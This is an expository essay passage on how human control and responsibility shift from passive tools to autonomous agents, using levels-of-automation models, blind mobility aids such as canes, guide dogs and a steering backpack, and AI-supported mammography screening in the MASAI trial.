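# How human control and responsibility for decisions change from passive tools to autonomous agents

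## Control, responsibility and the scales that run from tool to agent

Human control over a machine consists of the share of a task's decisions that a person still makes and the person's ability to notice when something goes wrong and stop it. A tool in the strict sense, such as a hammer, acts only while somebody uses it and attends to it. A software agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal somebody has set. It may work for hours while that person does something else. Between the two are assistants, which inform, advise or propose while a person performs the task and decides, and supervised machines, which perform the task themselves while a person watches and stands ready to step in. Since the 1970s engineers have tried to arrange these possibilities on scales of automation, and other engineers have replied that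 they have no single order. The scales don't cover who is responsible for the outcome, which is a related but separate question.

### One email, answered five ways

A customer emails the owner of a small joinery firm to ask whether the fitters could come on Friday instead of the following Monday.

If she answers by hand, she makes every decision, including several she would hardly call decisions. She decides that the message should be answered today. She checks the calendar, remembers that one of the fitters has hurt his back, chooses yes or no, and picks a tone that suits this customer.

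Now suppose that her mail program shows three short replies under the message: "Friday works", "Sorry, but only Monday" and "Let me check". She still decides whether to answer and what to say, and she can ignore all three. She has handed over only the task of listing possible replies. But the best answer may be "Friday, after two o'clock", and if it isn't on the list, she has to notice that it is missing.

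In the next version, the program reads the message, writes a complete reply and waits for her approval. Her only remaining decision is whether to send it. If she is busy and doesn't approve it, the customer gets no reply.

The program could instead tell her that it will send the reply in half an hour unless she vetoes it. The draft is the same, and she formally has the same power to stop it, but now she has to look at it in time. If she spends that half hour on the phone to a supplier, the program will offer the customer a Friday appointment without her having judged the reply at all.

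Finally, the program may answer without showing her anything. She decides once, in advance, which kinds of mail it may handle and by what rules, and after that she makes no decision about this customer unless she happens to go through her sent folder. (The designer Christopher Noessel calls software of this sort agentive: it watches a stream of data and acts for its user while the user attends to other things.)

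### The ten steps of Sheridan and Verplank

An older way to divide work between people and machines was to ask which does each task better. In 1951 Fitts published a list that rated people better at improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment, and machines better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and reasoning deductively. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, which reprints the list, calls it obviously out of date because sensors and computers now outperform people in several of its categories. The book also explains that the next proposal, the scale of ten levels, was meant to counter the common view that a system is either automated or not.

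*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) discusses underwater vehicles whose sensors and mechanical arms an operator controls from a distance. The operator might guide every movement of an arm, or tell a computer to fetch an object and wait while it does so, and many arrangements lie in between. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten steps, listed here alongside the joiner's email.

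| Step | What the person and the computer do | The email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job and leaves the computer only the execution | She writes the reply and the program transmits it |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | Three possible replies appear |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | Three replies appear, one of them highlighted |
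| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | One full draft appears, for her to send or ignore |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The draft goes out when she approves it |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The draft goes out in half an hour unless she vetoes it |
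| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards | A notice follows every reply |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only on request | She learns of the reply if she looks it up |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person if its own rules call for it | She hears only of replies that the program marks as unusual |
| 10 | The computer settles whether to do the job at all and, if so, whether to tell the person | The program settles which customers get an answer and which answers she hears about |

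The five versions of the email sit at steps 1, 2, 5, 6 and somewhere from 8 upwards. A person's silence counts as refusal at step 5 but as consent at step 6, a change that is easy to overlook in practice and that the scale marks well. From step 7 to step 10, the person can no longer prevent the action, and the steps differ only in what she finds out about it and, at step 10, in whether the system acts at all.

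The steps aren't evenly spaced, and it isn't obvious that there should be ten. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), reports that in 1998 he and his colleagues found an important step missing between 6 and 7, and his table adds it as 6.5. In the email example, this step might be a program that announces its reply at the moment of sending, which would give the owner no chance to veto but wouldn't be reporting after the fact either.

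### Four functions instead of one number

Before anyone can choose a reply to a message, a person or machine has to find the message among the others and work out what the sender wants. Inagaki points out that the scale addressed how far a machine can support or replace people in selecting an action and carrying it out. It did not cover the earlier steps of perceiving and understanding the situation.

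In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four ratings instead of a single position on one scale. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They argued that this choice matters because automation changes people's work as well as taking over some of it.

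Here is the email again, with rough ratings on each function. Two of the versions appear twice, because the original descriptions left something open.

| Version | Ten-step scale | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, unsorted inbox | 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| By hand, behind a filter that ranks her mail | 1 | High | High | Low | Low |
| Suggested replies | 2 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
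| Sent after approval; the program reads only this message | 5 | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Sent after approval; the program also reads her calendar and past orders | 5 | High | High | High | High |
| Sent unless vetoed | 6 | High | High | High | High |
| Sent unseen | 8 or above | High | High | High | High |

The two versions in which the owner answers mail by hand both score 1, because she writes and sends every word. But in the version with a filter, she answers only the mail that the filter puts in front of her. If it ranks the customer's question below forty newsletters, the customer gets no reply and the owner never learns there was a decision to make. A scale that starts at the choice of an action does not measure the filter's influence on which decisions reach her.

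The two approval versions also differ in how much the owner has to judge by, although she presses the same button and the number is 5 in both. When the program has read only the message, she knows that she must check the calendar herself. When it has also read the calendar, she has much less to judge by, because she sees a confident draft without the information behind it and can't tell from the draft if the calendar is a week out of date.

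An older typology of agents suggests that adding up the four ratings would not give a better single number. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) describes how Michael Lewis sorted agents in 1998 by the stages of a user's activity that they automate. A filter agent, such as an email filter that presents the most relevant messages, takes over perceiving, interpreting and evaluating. An adaptive agent takes over forming an intention, planning and acting, based on the user's past actions. These are nearly opposite halves of the work, and neither agent is further along the scale than the other. If their ratings added up to the same score, that score would hide which half the user still has to do. An's own proposal, for agents that help older people find health information, also describes low and high autonomy separately for each stage of the search, from identifying what the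 person needs to know to revising the question.

The ten steps are still needed alongside the four functions. Coarse ratings are identical for approval with the calendar, veto and unseen sending, although the owner's position is very different in each, and only the finer steps show the difference.

### The case against levels

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that autonomy is not a single quantity, whereas the repair made in 2000 still places the automation of each function on a line from less to more. The paper distinguishes two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, a thing's capability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their engineers allowed, and a sizeable team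 on Earth managed them in detail because a failure would have cost so much. The paper calls this under-reliance. It uses "over-trust" for the reverse, when a machine operates freely in a situation beyond its competence.

An email program that handles appointments faultlessly might still have to wait for approval each time, while one that can't tell a joke from a complaint might send its replies without anyone checking them. The second program ranks higher on the ten-step scale, even though it is worse. It therefore helps to use "autonomy" only for how far a system is designed to operate without a person's involvement, and to treat its capability separately. Researchers have used the word more loosely. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on the autonomy of people who use computers and found that they used "autonomy"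 and "agency" interchangeably, for a wide range of things, and that few defined either.

Bradshaw and colleagues add seven objections to levels in particular, some stronger than others. One is that levels give designers too little guidance. That is true, but it is hardly a fault in the original levels, since Sheridan has said he never meant them as "a prescription for designing automation". *Unsafe At Any Level*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes his remark in an attack on the use of levels for cars. Another objection is that levels encourage people to think of activities as happening in sequence when they happen at once. This too is partly a complaint about careless readers. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". In the passage of its 2012 report that Bradshaw and colleagues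 reprint, the board blamed a common misreading of Sheridan, in which a vehicle operates at one level and hands a complete task to the computer. The board wrote that a mission consists of many changing functions, each of which may have its own division of labour at a given time. The model of 2000 already allowed the division to differ by function, although a fixed profile doesn't show how it shifts from minute to minute.

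A finer scale would not answer two of the objections. First, the levels aren't consistently ordinal, because it is not always clear which of two actions counts as higher, as with the filter and the adaptive agent above. Second, a scale of who does what treats the work as a fixed quantity to be divided, but help changes the work. An owner who approves sixty drafts a day, instead of writing fifteen replies herself, has to check them against a calendar for kinds of errors she would never have made. She also needs to know things about the program that she never needed to know about a pen. Bradshaw and his co-authors conclude that designers should worry less about dividing tasks and more about whether people can observe, predict and redirect what the machine is doing.

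Some researchers also doubt whether levels predict anything. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the engineer David Kaber that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that this leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real-life observations. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, offers a modest defence of the approach he helped to create, arguing that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

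The scale is still useful as a vocabulary. Applied to one function, in one task, at one moment, it specifies exactly whether a person must approve a decision, may veto it, will be told afterward or won't be told at all. It stops being informative when used to rank whole systems or to plan a product's progress from low to high. The same caution applies to its descendants, such as the levels of driving automation and the newer scales that sort software agents by the role of their user.

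### Four senses of responsibility

Kaber also lists the criticism that levels of automation "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes", according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Probably no scale of automation could, partly because "responsibility" can mean several things.

Suppose the joiner's program told the customer that Friday was fine, without anyone checking the message, and no fitter came. The customer had taken a day's unpaid leave. The program's message and the outdated calendar it drew on were responsible in the sense that they helped cause the loss, as a burst pipe can be. The office manager had a duty to prevent the mistake because it was his job to keep the calendar current. He is probably not morally blameworthy if he was in hospital that week, but he is if he saw the warning on his screen and ignored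 it. If the firm's contract promises compensation for any missed appointment, the firm is legally liable and has to pay whether or not anybody there did anything wrong.

Software can cause a missed appointment even when the duty lay with an employee, and a company can have to pay for it even when nobody is to blame. Bradshaw et al. write that "only people are held responsible for consequences". This seems right about duty and blame, but it is false about causation and incomplete about liability, because the law can also make companies pay.

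A person can also lose most of their control over a task and still be held responsible for it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that automation had over the previous 15 years created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Communications of the ACM offers a thought experiment about such jobs. Two people must complete an assignment, but only one receives the instructions. The other is told only that her teammate may at some point be unable to continue, that she will then have to finish the work immediately and without notice, and that if the team fails, the fault will be entirely hers. Most people would call that unfair, and the four senses of responsibility help explain why. The arrangement gives her the duty and the blame in advance, but not the knowledge or time she would need to prevent the failure. In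 the opposite case, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, someone seems to deserve blame for a harm, but nobody had the control or knowledge that blame requires.

### Six questions

A level and a profile of four functions both leave out some of what bears on control. The four functions begin after somebody has set an aim, and they don't show who would spot a mistake. Six questions cover the rest, answered here for the email that the program sent without anyone seeing it first.

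1. Who sets the aim? The owner did, when she told the program to keep customers informed and the calendar full.
2. Who chooses the method? The program does. It picked the date and the words.
3. Who carries it out? The program again, as far as the email goes. The fitting itself would have been up to the fitters.
4. Who notices trouble? The customer, on Friday morning.
5. Who can stop it in time? Nobody could, once the message had gone and nobody at the firm knew of it. An override, the power to stop, change or reverse what a machine does, is worth little to a person who doesn't know that there is anything to override.
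6. Who had to answer afterwards? The firm answered to the customer, under the contract, and the manager answered to the owner. The question is about what happened, and whether they deserved it is a separate matter.

The same six questions apply to each of seven cases: mobility aids for blind people, software that screens mammograms, software that proposes designs, a learning thermostat, the airliner autopilot, cars, and software agents. The cases range from an object that moves only when a hand moves it to programs that may work for days on one instruction. The result of a mistake can be as minor as a cold bedroom or as serious as the loss of an aircraft. Comparing the cases can therefore show whether people keep more of the decisions when more is at stake or only when the machine can do less.

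## The white cane, the guide dog and a backpack that steers

A blind woman wants to walk from home to a chemist's across a busy road. She has to keep to the pavement, get past a parked bicycle, find the crossing and judge when the traffic has stopped. With a white cane, she does all of this herself. With a guide dog, she gives the directions while the dog picks a path around the bicycle, and the dog may refuse to leave the kerb if a car is coming. An experimental backpack built in Delft shifts across its wearer's back to steer them away from obstacles and towards light. Using the same walk for all three makes it easier to see what each aid takes over.

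### The cane as part of the arm

Someone using a cane for the first time feels a stick pressing against the palm, but with practice they come to feel the kerb instead. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty wrote of the blind man's stick that "its point has become an area of sensitivity". Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, pairs this with an example from Don Ihde, a philosopher of technology, in which a dentist feels the surface of a tooth at the end of a steel probe rather than the probe against his palm.

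Ihde drew on Martin Heidegger, who used the hammer as his example. Noessel also uses it as his model tool. A carpenter who is hammering doesn't think about the hammer. Heidegger called a tool in this state "ready-to-hand". If the hammer breaks, the carpenter stops to examine it as an object, and it becomes "present-at-hand". Similarly, while a cane works, its user can give her attention to the sound of the traffic. If it snaps halfway across the road, she has to think about the cane when she most needs to listen to the traffic.

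A white cane, like a crane, is under control because it goes only where its user sends it, not because it feels like part of the body. Vacura describes the same feeling in crane operators, who attend to the point where the load hangs and not to the levers, although an engine does the lifting. A clumsy beginner's cane is also under control, even though it still feels like a stick to them.

### What "extension" can mean

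The media theorist Marshall McLuhan claimed in *Understanding Media* that all technologies, not just the cane, extend the body or the nervous system to give people more power and speed. Clothing extends the skin, the wheel extends the feet and the radio extends hearing over long distances. Almost a century earlier, Ernst Kapp had claimed that artefacts copy even the shape of human organs. A hook copies a bent finger, and a bowl copies the hollow of the hand.

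Brey (2000), in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, looks for a version of this idea that has no counterexamples. Kapp's version fails on fishing nets, books and aeroplanes, which don't look much like any organ. McLuhan's fails on electric light, because no part of the human body gives off light. McLuhan's defenders could describe the functions more abstractly and say, for instance, that an ioniser and a hand both "transform matter", but Brey replies that this makes the claim hollow. David Rothenberg holds that technology extends human intentions. Brey finds this somewhat hard to make sense of and thinks it amounts to a theory of the will, not of human faculties.

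In Brey's own version, people start with their bodies and minds as means of carrying out their intentions, and every artefact adds to those means. An artefact does not have to resemble an organ to do this. A telescope amplifies what the eye already does, and a saw gives the arm a new ability, but both add to what a person can use to carry out an intention.

This seems right, but it doesn't distinguish the cane from the dog. Brey accepts that animals and people can be extensions too. A person imposes their will on an animal by training it, and an expert whom a landlord hires to calculate how much rice to plant extends the landlord's mental abilities. But the expert could get the calculation wrong or quit. If a guide dog extends its user's means as a cane does, it presumably still does so while refusing her command. So something can extend a person's means without being under that person's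 control.

Brey also notes that one artefact can serve several people at once. A seat belt protects the driver from injury and the insurer from a claim. This raises a worry about whose interests an aid serves, which McLuhan had put more sharply when he asked, "Who owns your extended eyes?" That's a fair question about an aid that follows somebody else's program, though nobody needs to ask it about a cane.

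### Rakes, grabbers and rods

Neuroscientists have tried to find out whether the extended arm is more than a figure of speech. They distinguish the body image, a person's conscious picture of their body, from the body schema, an unconscious representation the brain uses to plan and carry out movements. If a cane does become part of the arm, the change would probably appear in the body schema.

The best-known evidence comes from Japanese macaques, which don't normally use tools in the wild. In 1996 Atsushi Iriki and colleagues reported on monkeys that had learned to pull in distant food with a rake. Learning this takes about two weeks of intensive training, according to Iriki's later account, *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*. The researchers recorded from neurons in the parietal lobe that respond both to a touch on the hand and to things seen near it. After the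 monkeys used the rake, these neurons also responded to things seen in the space that only the rake could reach. This effect faded when the monkeys fetched the food by hand, according to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*.

Iriki's group concluded that the monkeys' brains had incorporated the rake into the body schema. The recordings show that the neurons' responses changed quickly, but the idea that the monkeys perceived the rake as part of their bodies is an interpretation, and other researchers have proposed different mechanisms for the same change. Later brain scans of a very small sample, three macaques in rake training, showed grey matter increasing by up to 17 per cent at the points of greatest change, with the earliest increases after one week. *Secondary somatosensory cortex of primates* reports that the increase went along with skill at using the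 rake.

In 2009 Lucilla Cardinali and colleagues looked for a similar effect in people. They recorded how participants reached for and grasped an object with the bare hand before and after using a mechanical grabber for ten minutes. Afterwards the participants' top speed was lower and came later, and the whole movement lasted longer. The opening of the fingers did not change. People with naturally long arms also reach more slowly in this way, so the group concluded in *Tool-use* that participants were moving as if their arms had grown.

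A second test in the same study supports this. The experimenter touched blindfolded participants on the right arm, and they pointed to the spot with the left index finger. *The Embodiment of Objects* reports that after using the 40-centimetre grabber, participants located touches on the elbow and middle fingertip farther apart than before. They were no longer holding the grabber during either test, so both measured an after-effect, not what people feel while they hold the tool.

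In a later experiment, *Tool use imagery triggers tool incorporation in the body schema*, Baccarini, Martel and colleagues (2014) found that the change appears even when people only imagine using a tool. In 2012 Cardinali's group compared grasping objects with the grabber and matching sizes with it. The systematic review *Body Schema plasticity of the arm* lists their conclusion that acting with a tool and judging with it may affect the body schema differently.

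*Tool-Use Training Induces Changes of the Body Schema* tested how far apart two touches on the skin felt after blindfolded participants used a cane to search for an object or to walk. After the search, distances on the forearm felt longer. After the walk, they felt longer on the forearm, the hand and even the calf, which wasn't involved in handling the cane. The study also had people walk blindfolded without a cane, to rule out walking as the cause. The effect on the calf doesn't quite fit the idea that the brain simply represents the arm as longer. The blindfolded participants were also beginners, who may differ from people with years of practice.

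Merleau-Ponty's claim was about feeling through the stick during use. Miller and colleagues came nearest to testing it in 2018, when they examined where people feel a touch on a rod. *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions* describes recent work showing that people can locate a touch precisely along a rod's whole length, and extends the question to two dimensions. The older assumption was that sensation moves to the tip, where William James had placed the surgeon's perception of the knife. *A Somatosensory Computation That Unifies Limbs and Tools* reports another of these experiments, in which 40 right-handed participants, their arms hidden behind a board, each received a 60-centimetre rod of wood or PVC. The analysis covered 38 of them because two could not follow the instructions. Feeling the whole rod is more useful to a cane user than feeling the tip, because an obstacle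 can hit the shaft.

The brain may use much the same mechanisms to locate touches on a hand and on a tool. *Alpha oscillations reflect similar mapping mechanisms for localizing touch* found no significant difference between hand and tool in the strength of two brain rhythms, and the patterns over the scalp were almost identical. This doesn't prove that no difference exists, but the result fits Merleau-Ponty's description better than the after-effects do, because it concerns touches on the tool itself.

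None of this measures control. *Emergence of sense of body ownership but not agency*, a study of virtual tools, found that the change in the body schema was associated with participants' feeling that the tool belonged to their body, not with their feeling that they controlled it.

### Guide dogs and BagSight

Dogs and motorised backpacks move by themselves, which canes don't. Rozendaal, van Beek and colleagues (2020), in *Shift and Blend*, wanted to describe how people experience such aids, and they used two axes to do it. One axis is how far an object serves the intentions of others, and the second is how far it appears to have intentions of its own. This gives four possibilities:

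| | Doesn't seem to have its own intentions | Seems to have its own intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the user's intentions | Tool: people use it for a purpose | Partner: people work with it towards a shared goal |
| Doesn't serve the user's intentions | Thing: people explore what it is | Agent: people try to understand what it wants and how to deal with it |

"Agent" here describes how something appears to a person, not whether its software plans several steps. The researchers took this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people can often predict a complicated system by assuming it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. A driver may say the car "wants" to avoid a traffic jam without believing it wants anything.

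The researchers interviewed six visually impaired people and a professional guide dog trainer for 30 to 60 minutes each, mostly about guide dogs. Their descriptions of the dogs fit three of the four boxes. The dog was a tool for the person who called his an instrument that walked two steps ahead of him, and for another who told her dog Juno to find the pole with the button at a crossing. But one dog knew a garden where he could find bread, and wouldn't come back until he had finished it, whatever his owner shouted. The trainer described a partnership in which the dog is physically in charge and the user has "the mental lead". The dog has to learn to steer around things that wouldn't block a dog but would block a companion who may be 1.90 metres tall and about a metre wide.

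BagSight, the backpack, is much simpler. It is a leather bag with two distance sensors, a light sensor and a motor that pulls in or lets out its straps. The bag moves away from obstacles and towards light. Sixteen master's students, none of them visually impaired, wore it in four sessions. In the first they explored how it worked, and in the second they closed their eyes and learned to trust it. In the third they wore blindfolds and had to find their way to a light, while the sound of fireworks from the same place suggested a party. In the fourth the researchers moved the light and the sound apart, so the bag pulled the students towards the light, which they couldn't see, and away from the sound of the party.

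The students' descriptions partly resembled those of the dog owners. Some called the bag a kind of eyes or an obstacle detector. Others thought it was afraid of obstacles, and after the third session one student said it had pulled harder near the party because "It wanted to go to the fireworks." Some enjoyed having something alive on their backs, and a few called it a buddy. But the students described partnership less clearly than the dog owners did, which the researchers attributed to the bag's few abilities.

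It can't have wanted that, even in Dennett's loose sense, because BagSight had no sensor for sound and was following the light. The student's explanation predicted the bag's behaviour correctly while light and sound were in the same place, but would have failed once they were apart. This kind of mistake would be dangerous for a blind person who relied on such a device outdoors, because the wrong explanation would seem right until it failed.

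The study can show that the same object may seem to people like a tool one moment and like something with a will of its own the next. It can't show how common either experience is, because it included only sixteen students and a handful of dog owners, and the researchers report what people said rather than how many followed the pull and how many followed the sound. They also point out that engineering students may be more likely than most people to think about how a device works. No blind person wore the bag, so the study doesn't show whether it would help anyone cross a road. Both axes describe appearances, so a dog with plenty of intentions of his own can seem like an instrument, and a bag that follows two rules can seem to have intentions.

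### A dog that refuses

Guide dogs learn to obey commands and also to disobey some of them, which people often call intelligent disobedience. One of the interviews in Delft describes how a dog halts when its owner wants to cross and it isn't safe: "You could do whatever you want, but the dog stayed."

The user still chooses the destination, here the chemist's, and the dog has vetoed only one step on the way. None of the ten levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale covers this arrangement, in which the person proposes an action and the aid vetoes it. A low level would suggest that the dog takes few decisions away from its user, yet it can overrule her at the kerb.

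This division works because a needless stop delays her by a minute, while walking on when the dog should have stopped could kill her. An aid that can only hold her back at the kerb therefore can't do much harm when it's wrong. The same veto would be much less safe in the middle of the road, where standing still is dangerous too.

An owner needs to distinguish a protective refusal from ordinary stubbornness, but at first she often can't. In both the garden and the kerb examples, she gives a command and nothing happens, although the dog is pursuing his own aim in the garden and protecting hers at the kerb. Rozendaal and colleagues note that the benefit of a refusal may not be immediately clear to an owner who can't see the threat. She can listen for an engine, ask a passer-by or wait and repeat the command, but she mostly has to rely on how this dog has behaved before. This is one reason why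 a dog needs further training with each new owner.

*Communication, Machines & Human Augmentics* (Novak, Archer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes agency, the ability to act effectively towards one's goals, from sense of agency, which suffers when a device allows something other than what its user intends. A guide dog that refuses to lead its owner in front of a car frustrates her at that moment but improves her chances of getting to the chemist's. A designer who asked only whether users felt in control would count the dog's refusal as a fault.

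### Devices that move the wearer

Neither the dog nor BagSight can walk for the person. The dog's handler could let go of the harness and step into the road alone, and BagSight's wearer could ignore its soft pull. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026) discusses devices that give the wearer less freedom to refuse. In electrical muscle stimulation, a computer sends current to a muscle to make it contract. Some of these systems only prompt a movement, but others produce movements that the wearer may find difficult or impossible to resist in the moment.

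Such a device is closer to the body than any cane, since it works through the wearer's own arm, but it can leave the wearer with less control than a guide dog does. One system triggers the muscles faster than a person could react, so that a photographer can press the shutter in time for a high-speed picture. The wearer can't veto that movement, because the device is useful only if it acts before they could. They decide earlier, when they put the device on and agree to what it may do.

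Moving somebody's body doesn't always take control away from them. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (Tummala and Hartmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which people identified shapes by touch better when they chose the movements and an experimenter moved their hand than when they moved their own hand along a path the experimenter had chosen. Choosing the movements seems to have mattered more than supplying the force. Choosing doesn't always help, since people who followed a maze by touch did worse when they chose their own way than when they followed a prescribed path. Still, the shape experiment shows why we have to ask separately who chooses the method and who carries it out. An exoskeleton that lifts its wearer's leg when she decides to take a step may leave her in control of the walk.

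Mueller and his co-authors developed their list of problems at a five-day workshop with 24 experts. They suggest a kill switch for every such system as a relatively easy first step. A kill switch would help more with a slow exoskeleton than with the photographer's finger, and it wouldn't deal with pressure from other people. They mention systems that enforce breaks by moving a user's hands away from the keyboard, and an employer with a deadline could override those breaks. The worker would then have a device on her body that somebody else controlled, which is roughly what McLuhan worried about.

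### Six answers for three aids

| | White cane | Guide dog | BagSight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim? | The user | The user, apart from lapses such as the bread | The wearer, although the program always pulls towards light |
| Who chooses the method? | The user | The user chooses the route, and the dog chooses the path and may refuse a step | The program suggests a direction, and the wearer decides whether to follow it |
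| Who carries it out? | The user | The user and the dog together | The wearer walks, and the bag only pulls |
| Who notices trouble? | The user, by ear and as far as the cane reaches | Often the dog | The sensors detect some obstacles, and the wearer has to notice the rest |
| Who can stop it in time? | The user | Either of them | The wearer, who can ignore the pull |
| Who had to answer afterwards? | Usually the user, or the maker if the cane was faulty | The user or the organisation that trained the dog, depending on what went wrong | In the experiment, the researchers |

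The last row is the least certain, because it depends on the accident and on local law. Suppose the dog leads its owner into a cyclist. The dog helped to cause the collision, but it can't have a legal duty or pay compensation. If it had never learned to stop for bicycles, the duty lay with the people who trained it. If the owner pulled it forward after it stopped, she may well be to blame. If the dog was well trained and its owner was careful, but it failed to notice the cyclist, perhaps nobody is to blame, although somebody may still have to pay for the damage.

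Muscle stimulation makes this harder. Mueller and colleagues ask, but don't answer, who is responsible if a system malfunctions and the wearer's arm injures somebody: the wearer, the hardware engineer, the software developer, the designer or the manufacturer. The wearer does not seem responsible for the blow itself, because her arm moved against her will and she had no more control over it than the person it hit. But she might still be at fault for wearing the device in a crowd after it had misfired at home.

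## Mammography software that advises a radiologist

Mammography software advises a radiologist about an X-ray image of the breast, and she is free to ignore the advice. She decides whether the patient should come back for more tests, and she signs the decision. Formally, she has almost as much control as the user of a white cane. But the advice concerns the same question she has to answer, so it can change what she concludes from the image and what a court later expects her to have seen.

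### From image to recall

A standard screening examination consists of two X-ray views of each breast. The radiologist looks for lumps, distorted tissue and specks of calcium, then either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests, such as another scan or a biopsy. Radiologists find cancer in about five of every thousand women screened, and most of the women they recall do not have cancer.

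A single reader misses some cancers, so European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every examination. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per thousand women than single reading. At that rate, a second radiologist has to read more than two thousand examinations to find one more cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Readers who are unsure can refer a case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look at it again and decide together.

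### What a score of 10 means

Lång and her colleagues tested Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, in southwest Sweden. It gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. The score is a rank, not a probability, and the calibration aims to put roughly a tenth of screening examinations at each number. A 10 therefore means that the software rates the image as more suspicious than about nine in ten others. Most women with a 10 are healthy, though the cancers do cluster there, as the trial's first analysis showed:

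| Score | Radiologists who read the image | Women | Cancers found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

So the score also determined how many radiologists read each image. The radiologist can reject the software's advice about recall, which is at about step 3 or 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The number of readers is closer to step 7, because the researchers set the score threshold in advance and the software applied it without a radiologist approving each case. The joiner's mail filter similarly influenced which messages reached her, but here at least one radiologist still reads every image.

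For scores of 8 and above, the software also marks suspicious spots. The radiologists read the image without these marks before switching them on, which gave them a chance to form their own view of each spot. But they could see the overall score from the start, because Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They reasoned that radiologists should recall fewer healthy women if they know that cancer is very unlikely, and overlook fewer cancers if they know that it is fairly likely.

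Screening programmes can also hide the software's advice from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the software's result. If the software's score passed a set limit, the case went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the radiologists' judgements independent but doesn't save them time.

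### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial is called MASAI, for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the software or to the usual reading by two radiologists without it. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists knew which group's images they were reading because they rolled a die before each session to choose the group.

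Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the detection and workload figures in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. These results cover interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

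| | With the software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

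Radiologists using the software found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened, did 44 per cent fewer readings and raised hardly any more false alarms. This is a strong result, especially since older detection software had increased false alarms and costs without enough benefit to justify its use.

Some accounts overstate the result for interval cancers, the trial's main outcome. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) presented it as a 12 per cent reduction. But a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and they did.

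Radiologists found 76 more cancers with the software, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do, although the number of low-grade ones did not rise. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra diagnoses prevented more serious disease.

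The radiologists did not follow all the software's advice. It flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk, and the instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists should keep the final decision, and this seems right, at least for this program. But 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening, and they all worked at one unit with one make of scanner.

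### Twelve wrong suggestions

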